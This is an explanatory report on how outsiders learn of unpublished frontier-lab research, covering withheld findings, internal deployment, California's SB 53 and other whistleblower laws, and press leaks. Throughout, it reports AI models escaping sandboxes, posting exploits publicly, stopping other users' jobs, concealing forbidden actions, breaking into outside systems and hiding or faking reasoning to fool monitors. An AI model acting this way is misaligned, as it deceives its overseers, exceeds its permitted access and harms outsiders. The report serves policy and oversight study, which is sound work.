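# How outsiders learn about unpublished research at frontier AI labs

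## What frontier labs leave unpublished, and how to judge a channel

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They publish a lot, including research papers and, for most major models, a system card, which is a long document on what the model can do and how the company tested it. They also withhold a lot. Training methods, test results, safety findings and records of how models behaved can stay inside a company for months or permanently.

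Outsiders can learn about this work in several ways, none of them complete. An employee may go to a regulator or a journalist. A government institute may test a model before its release. Some labs let outside evaluators work inside their systems or show them confidential evidence. Laws in a few places now require labs to publish certain documents and report certain incidents. Occasionally, someone outside notices the effects of an internal experiment.

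### Five kinds of unpublished work

Labs guard their training methods most closely. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives little detail about the training data beyond describing it as a proprietary mix of web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

Capability results on unreleased models are scores and demonstrations from systems the public cannot use. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted that its release was still months away. OpenAI announced the score, but a lab can also keep such results private.

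Safety findings are results about how to make models safer or where current safeguards fail. For example, Anthropic disclosed that late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it had found oversights in its own process. These oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Any other lab that monitors its models in the same way can use that information.

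Records of misbehaviour during training or testing are more specific, and usually more embarrassing. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer environment and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its exploit, unasked, on obscure but public websites. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation job, it took down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions tried to conceal actions they had taken and appeared to recognise as forbidden. One had used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, and its reasoning included a plan to keep the final answer from looking too accurate. Anthropic acknowledged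 that it didn't know the level of risk when it first gave these versions to staff.

The last kind is figures on how much of the lab's own research AI does. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists other numbers that labs could give, including how long models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

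The categories overlap, and a gap in one can weaken the evidence in another. Anthropic found that its models' capabilities had begun to rise faster before Mythos Preview, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where it placed the break in the trend. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the change to human research rather than to AI speeding up AI development, which would produce roughly the same pattern. Anthropic conceded that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance were "research-sensitive". External reviewers got more detail, but everyone else has to trust Anthropic on whether AI was already speeding up AI development, because the answer depends on an unpublished training method.

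### Models in use before the public hears of them

Much of this work concerns internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of a model for its own purposes, such as writing code or running experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, limits the term to systems available only to their developer. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a lab while customers use them too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a released model when the lab runs it internally with stronger capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. The broader definition is more useful because outsiders can learn only so much from a public version about how the same model behaves with its safeguards off and access to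 the company's code base.

The interval between internal use and release varies a great deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, and OpenAI's own staff may well have had it for longer. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour that was the first of its kind at the company. It announced the model on 7 April but decided against general release, giving access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Delaney and colleagues describe the interval between those dates as "at least six weeks", and "at least" is fair because some staff must have handled the model before wide internal use began.

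Labs do not intend to release some of the models they build. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. According to the report, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. All of these dates and descriptions come from the labs themselves. Outsiders can't measure how long a lab has kept a model private if the lab never mentions it, so the known gaps are a poor guide to the longest ones.

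### Safety research that stays inside

Withholding safety research is different from protecting a product, because the research would make everyone's products safer. The fullest account of whether labs withhold it is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The author collected statements from current and former lab staff, and was confident that the leading labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why.

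Testimony about OpenAI is mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published", referring mainly to work on practical problems such as abuse, bias and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research on existential risk does get published, but acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for "publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". These accounts can all be true, since they cover different teams and years. At Anthropic, two researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited by the effort it takes and, by one account, by commercial and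 misuse concerns.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper deserved publication (extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Former researchers also told the newspaper that the lab had held back work that showed Google's models in a weak light and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Protecting Google's image does not as easily explain withholding the work on OpenAI's models.

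The testimony shows that more than one lab withholds safety results and that commercial considerations play some part in this. Outsiders can't calculate what share a lab withholds, because they don't know how many safety results it produces in a year.

### Why labs withhold, and why outsiders want to know

Trade secrecy is the most obvious motive for withholding research. Charnock and colleagues point out that even disclosing how a lab divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or alert competitors to a new training run long before release. The motive grows stronger as models get better at research. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell its rivals a model that speeds up its own research.

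Security is a better reason for withholding research than critics sometimes admit. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for much more openness but acknowledges that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection. Delaney and colleagues want detailed reporting, but they would send the material on insider threats to regulators confidentially because a malicious employee could use it as a guide. Misuse is a related concern, since a published method for bypassing a released model's safeguards helps attackers immediately. Some safety techniques can also make models more capable.

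Labs may also withhold research to protect their reputations. A lab that admits its models work for long stretches with little supervision may attract regulators and bad headlines. The MATS author also speculates, and says so, that a lab might hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, because publishing it would invite the question of why the lab does not use it. There is some precedent in the car industry. The post cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a private competitive edge. But the author thinks most unpublished safety work today stays unpublished because writing a good paper takes time and many useful engineering improvements do not look like papers.

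On the other side, METR's main argument is that AI differs from products that mostly endanger their customers. A car still in the factory endangers hardly anyone, but a powerful model can do harm before release if it is stolen, if staff misuse it, or if it pursues goals its developers did not intend while it has access to their systems. The public then bears a risk it does not know about and has not agreed to. Governments also have an interest in disclosure, because figures on automated research would give them early warning of faster progress, and they could use the months before a release to prepare. Secrecy also hurts outside researchers and rival labs, who may repeat work already done or release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer.

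Publication alone does not satisfy all of these interests. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz writes that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because people outside the labs have little access to the results of tests on unreleased models.

As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sharing details confidentially with regulators and trusted third parties. This deals fairly well with trade secrets and security, which are reasons to keep details from competitors and attackers but not to hide a problem from a regulator bound by confidentiality. It does little to address labs' concerns about their reputations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that labs benefit in the end when someone spots a worrying practice early. That may be true, but the lab's reputation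 suffers now and the benefit is uncertain, which is one reason legislators have not left disclosure up to the labs.

### The laws and whom they cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of the largest models and places heavier obligations on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, 2026). It covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its revenue threshold for large developers is identical to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New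 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also focuses on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. Some of its main obligations don't apply until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

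The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models on the EU market since August 2025, with stricter rules for models that pose systemic risk. Its Code of Practice, a guide to compliance, binds only the companies that choose to sign it. Delaney and colleagues caution that the Act does not explicitly settle whether it covers a lab's internal use of a model.

### Five questions and a test case

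Channels as different as a leak to a newspaper and a quarterly filing need a common yardstick. Five questions provide one.

1. What triggers it? A release, an accident, a date in the calendar or one person's conscience will each bring out different things.
2. What does the outsider see? It may be the model itself, the raw records, a redacted report or somebody's recollection.
3. Can anyone check it? An evaluator who can rerun a test is better placed than one who has only the lab's description of it.
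4. Who else learns of it? A warning that stops at one government office does nothing for other labs or for the public.
5. How soon does it arrive? A finding that comes out after the model has been in use for months may be accurate and of little help.

The Mythos Preview system card does very well on breadth of access but rather badly on letting outsiders check its claims. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, and the model's limited release to partners triggered this one. Readers got a summary of the incidents with selected excerpts, but could not rerun the episodes. For the separate risk report on the model, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to its technical staff and promised to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. The card reached everyone at once, six weeks after the model went into internal use.

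A hypothetical case helps in comparing channels. Researchers at a frontier lab find that a new training method makes an internal model hide its mistakes. The lab plans neither a paper nor a release, and nobody outside the lab has been harmed. The finding would still matter elsewhere, because a rival could develop a similar method and not know what to look for. The lab's silence can be explained without bad intent, since the method is a trade secret, the researchers have no solution to publish alongside the problem, and a proper write-up would take them away from other work.

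## Legal channels for employees who report concerns

Many frontier lab employees work in California, where the most important law for a researcher who reports a concern outside the team is SB 53. It added a short chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The chapter protects safety specialists who fear a catastrophe fairly well, but gives other employees much less protection.

### Who can report, and about what

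In the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
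- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, gives a broad reading and a narrow one. The broad reading might include anyone who works on information security, because protecting the weights is part of the job, while the narrow one would include only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI suspects that most staff whose work relates to AI safety qualify, but expects that a court may have to decide. In the hypothetical case, researchers whose job is to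 study deception in models would probably qualify, but colleagues who found the problem while developing the training method for some other purpose might not.

A covered employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from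 lawful activity of the federal government do not count.

LawAI finds odd gaps in this definition. It might exclude a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate accidents, because no single incident would be large enough. It might also exclude a huge cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out. By comparison, New York's general whistleblower law can protect someone who reports a significant danger to one person.

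SB 53 protects employees who report dangers that have not yet caused harm. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the bill changed in the legislature, concluded that it protects workers only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. However, the requirement of actual harm is part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is a covered employee. A whistleblower also doesn't have to prove how much damage a risk would cause, which one privacy advocate told the newspaper would take "a crystal ball". The statute requires only reasonable cause. Even so, an employee has to guess how a court would later judge an estimate of deaths from a new technology, and LawAI is probably right that many will keep quiet instead.

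### Where the report can go

A covered employee can take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that the term may not include members of Congress, and questions whether "Attorney General" means the California or the U.S. Attorney General. The state official seems more likely, because the same section of the statute lets employees use a hotline that California's Attorney General runs.

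The hotline offers some confidentiality, although LawAI criticises this route for lacking it. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that existing law requires the state to keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during its initial review of a call. Employees can't count on the same confidentiality once an investigation is under way.

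The list of recipients leaves out journalists, other labs, independent safety organisations and the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which labs must report critical safety incidents. Employees can report a violation of the law to that office under older legislation, but they have no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Labs above SB 53's revenue threshold must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, so it needs a way to reply without knowing who the employee is. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. This requirement does not cover officers or directors whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

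Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the internal process, but LawAI explains that protection against retaliation still depends on reasonable cause. Someone could therefore use the process as the law intends, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the new chapter. Anonymity may not last long if only a few people know about a training result, and the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person who reported it.

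### Protection against retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation for a protected report can sue. They must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision to fire or punish them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

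The shift in the burden of proof is valuable because companies seldom admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would probably not have helped her, because concerns about a consumer product would have to meet the law's threshold for catastrophe.

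The remedies are less certain than the procedure. Luskin complains that the chapter does not mention back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, all common in whistleblower laws, and that it lets employers send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI, however, expects a successful employee to receive damages, because the new remedies add to those already in the Labor Code.

Government fines do less to deter retaliation than the threat of a lawsuit from the employee. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, a very small sum for a large lab. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary for employers, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation among the consequences of non-compliance, but in the statute that penalty applies to offences such as failing to publish a required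 document or report an incident.

### What the state can do with it

The Attorney General can pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined, and must not publish anything about individual reports.

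The Attorney General can sue for penalties if an employee's report reveals that a large developer violated SB 53's transparency rules. The state has far fewer legal options when the report reveals a danger but no violation. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

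A report of the hypothetical finding could therefore reach California's government quickly, perhaps months before any publication, without being passed on. The list of bodies to which the state may send the report does not include a rival lab developing a similar training method. The annual summary would come later and would probably lack the technical detail the rival would need.

### Why contractors and most other staff fall outside

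Earlier versions of SB 53 protected far more people. In the summer of 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as covering employees and contractors of large developers. Amendments in early September removed contractors and limited the main protection to employees in safety roles. The committee's later analysis lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

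The fullest explanation comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the protection unfairly. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. Trade secrets are a real concern, but they are a weaker argument here than they seem, because the law protects confidential reports to officials and managers, not disclosures to competitors.

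The exclusion matters because labs often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other safety tests. They may see a problem before permanent staff do. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties, and federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already do so, according to the Public Press.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees outside safety roles. Under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer cannot stop an employee from giving information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights and creates new duties for labs, so employees have more violations to report. An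 ordinary software engineer can therefore tell the state that a lab has hidden a critical safety incident, made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or ignored its published safety framework.

Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors either. LawAI suggests someone who works full-time for one lab on a long contract could argue they are really an employee, but this is an uncomfortable argument to make after losing a job. SB 53 gives no protection to staff of outside evaluation companies.

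### When the finding breaks no law

Most whistleblower laws are designed for reports of wrongdoing. They work for fraud, where the hidden conduct is usually the offence itself, but they work badly for AI research, because a lab can discover something alarming without breaking any rule and may be legally free to keep it secret.

What an employee could report would depend on the details of the hypothetical finding. If the model hid its mistakes from monitoring during real work inside the lab, and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, the lab would have 15 days to report it as a critical safety incident. An employee could report the lab's failure to do so. If the same behaviour appeared only in a test designed to elicit it, there would be no incident to report. If the model merely concealed bugs in its code, it would be hard to argue that more than 50 lives were at risk.

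The lab's public statements can also give employees grounds for a report. Suppose the lab told the public that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of deception, then learned otherwise. Repeating the statement could violate SB 53's ban on materially false claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, and any employee could report that. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. An employee with an alarming result may therefore be in a stronger legal position if the lab has made strong public claims about its safeguards than if it has said nothing.

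Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, used a similar argument against the company in 2021. Before leaving, she had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, including research by Facebook staff that found Instagram made body-image problems worse for a substantial minority of teenage girls. Facebook could legally conduct that research and keep it private. But Haugen's lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, arguing that Facebook had misled investors because its public statements did not match what it knew.

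Haugen also gave the documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its "Facebook Files" series that September, and she testified before the Senate in October. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram and published two of the research presentations, with notes disputing the newspaper's interpretation. The public could then compare the slides with both accounts, which a confidential complaint would not have allowed. But the law protected Haugen's complaints to the SEC much more strongly than her disclosure to the newspaper, even though the newspaper brought the research to public attention. An employee who followed her example at a frontier lab would also have less protection for going to the press than to regulators, because SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

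### The federal bill and the European route

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would more directly address dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and MeriTalk reported that two members of the House planned a companion bill. The Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has applied this standard to government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

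They use the Hugging Face incident as an example. Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body. No current federal whistleblower law clearly protects that warning. Under SB 53, the employee would need to be in a safety role and either have reasonable cause to fear catastrophic harm or point to a violation, such as the company ignoring its own safety framework. Under Grassley's bill, a specific and substantial danger would be enough.

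The bill also has stronger remedies. Luskin notes that it would void agreements that force employees into arbitration, and reads it as covering independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, however, say that a later version added contractors. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the amendment has a better chance than the original. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the original bill, lists no progress since its referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to that committee's chairman in support. As of late August 2026, neither version had become law.

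In November 2025 the European Commission launched an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act directly to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the AI Office can reply without learning who they are. The Commission said the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. Until then, they had to rely on other laws that their report might also involve, such as those on product safety or data protection.

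The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. It also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct doesn't strictly violate the rule. This could help employees report research findings, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a lab that found a serious problem and ignored it might well be in breach. The benefit to an engineer in San Francisco is doubtful. They could report to the AI Office, but if their employer then fired them, they would probably have to fight the dismissal under American law.

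### What labs promise their own staff

Until 2024, the contracts at some labs were a bigger obstacle to reporting concerns than any gap in the law. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and had threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also prohibited them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the report, OpenAI said that it would not take back equity that employees had already earned, removed the terms from its departure papers and released most former employees from them.

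On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). The employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information about risks if other channels had failed.

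Legislators and companies have since granted parts of this. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and requires large labs to have an anonymous internal reporting process. It does not provide for an independent organisation to receive reports. It also leaves room for contracts that bar only public criticism, because it does not protect reports made to the public. The law does not mention equity, so an employee who lost shares because of a protected report could call that retaliation, but would have to persuade a court.

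OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Under the policy, employees can report problems internally, including through an anonymous hotline, and remain free to go to government agencies. The policy also prohibits retaliation. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

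These policies can cover more people and subjects than the law does, but a company interprets its own policy. That weakness became obvious in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers said they were punished for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and argued that they had followed the working norms of the time. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, nobody at the company would know what was allowed. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers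 professionally, took the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

The facts are still in dispute, but the researchers' jobs were close to the core of SB 53's definition of a covered employee, so the case is a useful test of how far the law goes. The law would protect them if they reported a catastrophic risk to a manager or to the state. Their letter emphasises the freedom to work through problems with independent safety organisations, which the law does not protect, even when those outside experts are best able to judge whether a finding is serious.

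### How often insiders come forward

The best evidence on whether employees reveal corporate secrets comes from research on fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who brought to light 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than the SEC (7%) or auditors (10%). Journalists and industry regulators also exposed a sizeable share. No single group found most of the fraud, and the bodies with a formal duty to look for it often missed it.

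Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This often applies in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap fits the authors' view that rewards encourage employees to speak. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

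The comparison with AI has limits. The study includes only frauds that someone eventually discovered, so it can't show how many stayed hidden. Fraud also leaves financial records and victims, while a worrying experiment may leave no evidence outside the lab's records. Employees are therefore probably even more important as sources of information about AI research than about fraud, because regulators and journalists have less to find on their own.

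SB 53 provides no reward for whistleblowers, and adding one might not change much at the current level of penalties. The SEC gives whistleblowers up to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, a fraction of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. A well-paid researcher might care more about a reliable promise that they can keep their shares than about a reward.

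No report by a covered employee under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026. Alleged violations have come to light in other ways. In September, an outside watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The watchdog did not need a source inside the company, because it only had to notice that a document was missing.

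In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and says OpenAI admitted this number to the office. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of these incidents. Employees would have legal protection if they gave those details to the investigators with reasonable cause to believe that the details reveal a violation of the law.

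Some may have done so already. A confidential report, which the public has no right to see, could have helped start the investigation without appearing in a court filing. The Attorney General's first annual summary, due in 2027, may show whether any covered employees have used the law.

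## What employees tell reporters and the public

Employees can talk to a reporter, resign publicly or sign an open letter even if what they found isn't illegal. They don't need to file a form or go through a government office, but the law protects few of the people who speak out in these ways. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did all three in 2026.

### How a leak becomes a story

A leak often starts with one person, who may be well informed, mistaken or angry with a manager. The reporter looks for others who know about the same events, and agrees with each source on how the story will describe them. "A person familiar with the matter" could be an engineer, an investor or an outside adviser. Before publication, the reporter asks the company for comment, which may deny the claim, add context or stay silent. Readers see the finished story, usually without any documents.

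In a typical example from the end of July 2026, Reuters cited three sources who said that OpenAI, which had just disclosed the Hugging Face incident, was investigating further incidents involving its agents. The company and outside experts were going through logs from earlier in the year to find out what had happened. In the version that CTech carried, Reuters said it could not determine the number, exact timing or circumstances of the further incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies later published reports admitting that their agents' misbehaviour had gone further than first reported, which fits what the three sources had said.

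Sources often have good reason to be vague, because the details that would let another researcher check a claim would often also identify the person who made it. If six people ran an experiment and a story names the model, the date and the test, the company knows whom to question.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases from recent months in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). In both internal testing and the real world, models had reportedly bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes (sealed test environments), hijacked websites, set up message boards, prompted themselves and tried to get around monitors.

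The public already knew about several incidents, but not the scale. In one, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and in another they breached an Australian government website. Mills's sources said many other incidents had not yet become public and that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

The figure came from unnamed sources. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company was pausing training on its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, but did not say how many incidents there had been. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that the company's review was slower than he would have liked. For Anthropic, Mills pointed to an outside safety organisation that the company had commissioned to examine its models, and to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That model had tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in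 one set of tests. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments, in which the model could not solve the task without escaping.

Readers could not tell what most of the incidents were. The total included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from tests resembling red-teaming, which are meant to provoke misbehaviour, but Mills did not report how many, and that is the number readers most need. Labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a large total. At the rate in the Opus 5.5 experiments, a lab would record 10,000 escape attempts after about 670,000 runs, even if nothing ever went wrong in ordinary use. The story is compatible with all the incidents coming from tests, but also with 200 cases of a model misbehaving in real use, which would be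 only 1% of 20,000 incidents.

Some incidents belong in both categories. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) explained in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately testing models with relaxed safeguards when those models broke into real companies' systems. The models were still trying to complete their assigned security tests. A useful breakdown would therefore separate tests that stayed contained from tests that affected outsiders.

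METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller but easier to check. It lists 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use, and 2 that companies shared anonymously. It keeps these separate from the cheating METR found in its own evaluations. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. The figure of more than 80 in California's lawsuit against OpenAI covers only losses of control, a far narrower category than problematic behaviour, so it and "tens of thousands" could both be correct.

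Mills also reported disagreement among insiders. Some people at OpenAI considered the Hugging Face incident a one-off, caused by unusual testing of an unreleased model, and expected later disclosures to be less severe. Other executives and safety researchers doubted that any lab could anticipate every way around its guardrails.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Mills's second story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people wanted to deploy future frontier models only internally, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

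Labs monitor models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The sources' most important claim about research was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. The sources also said that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

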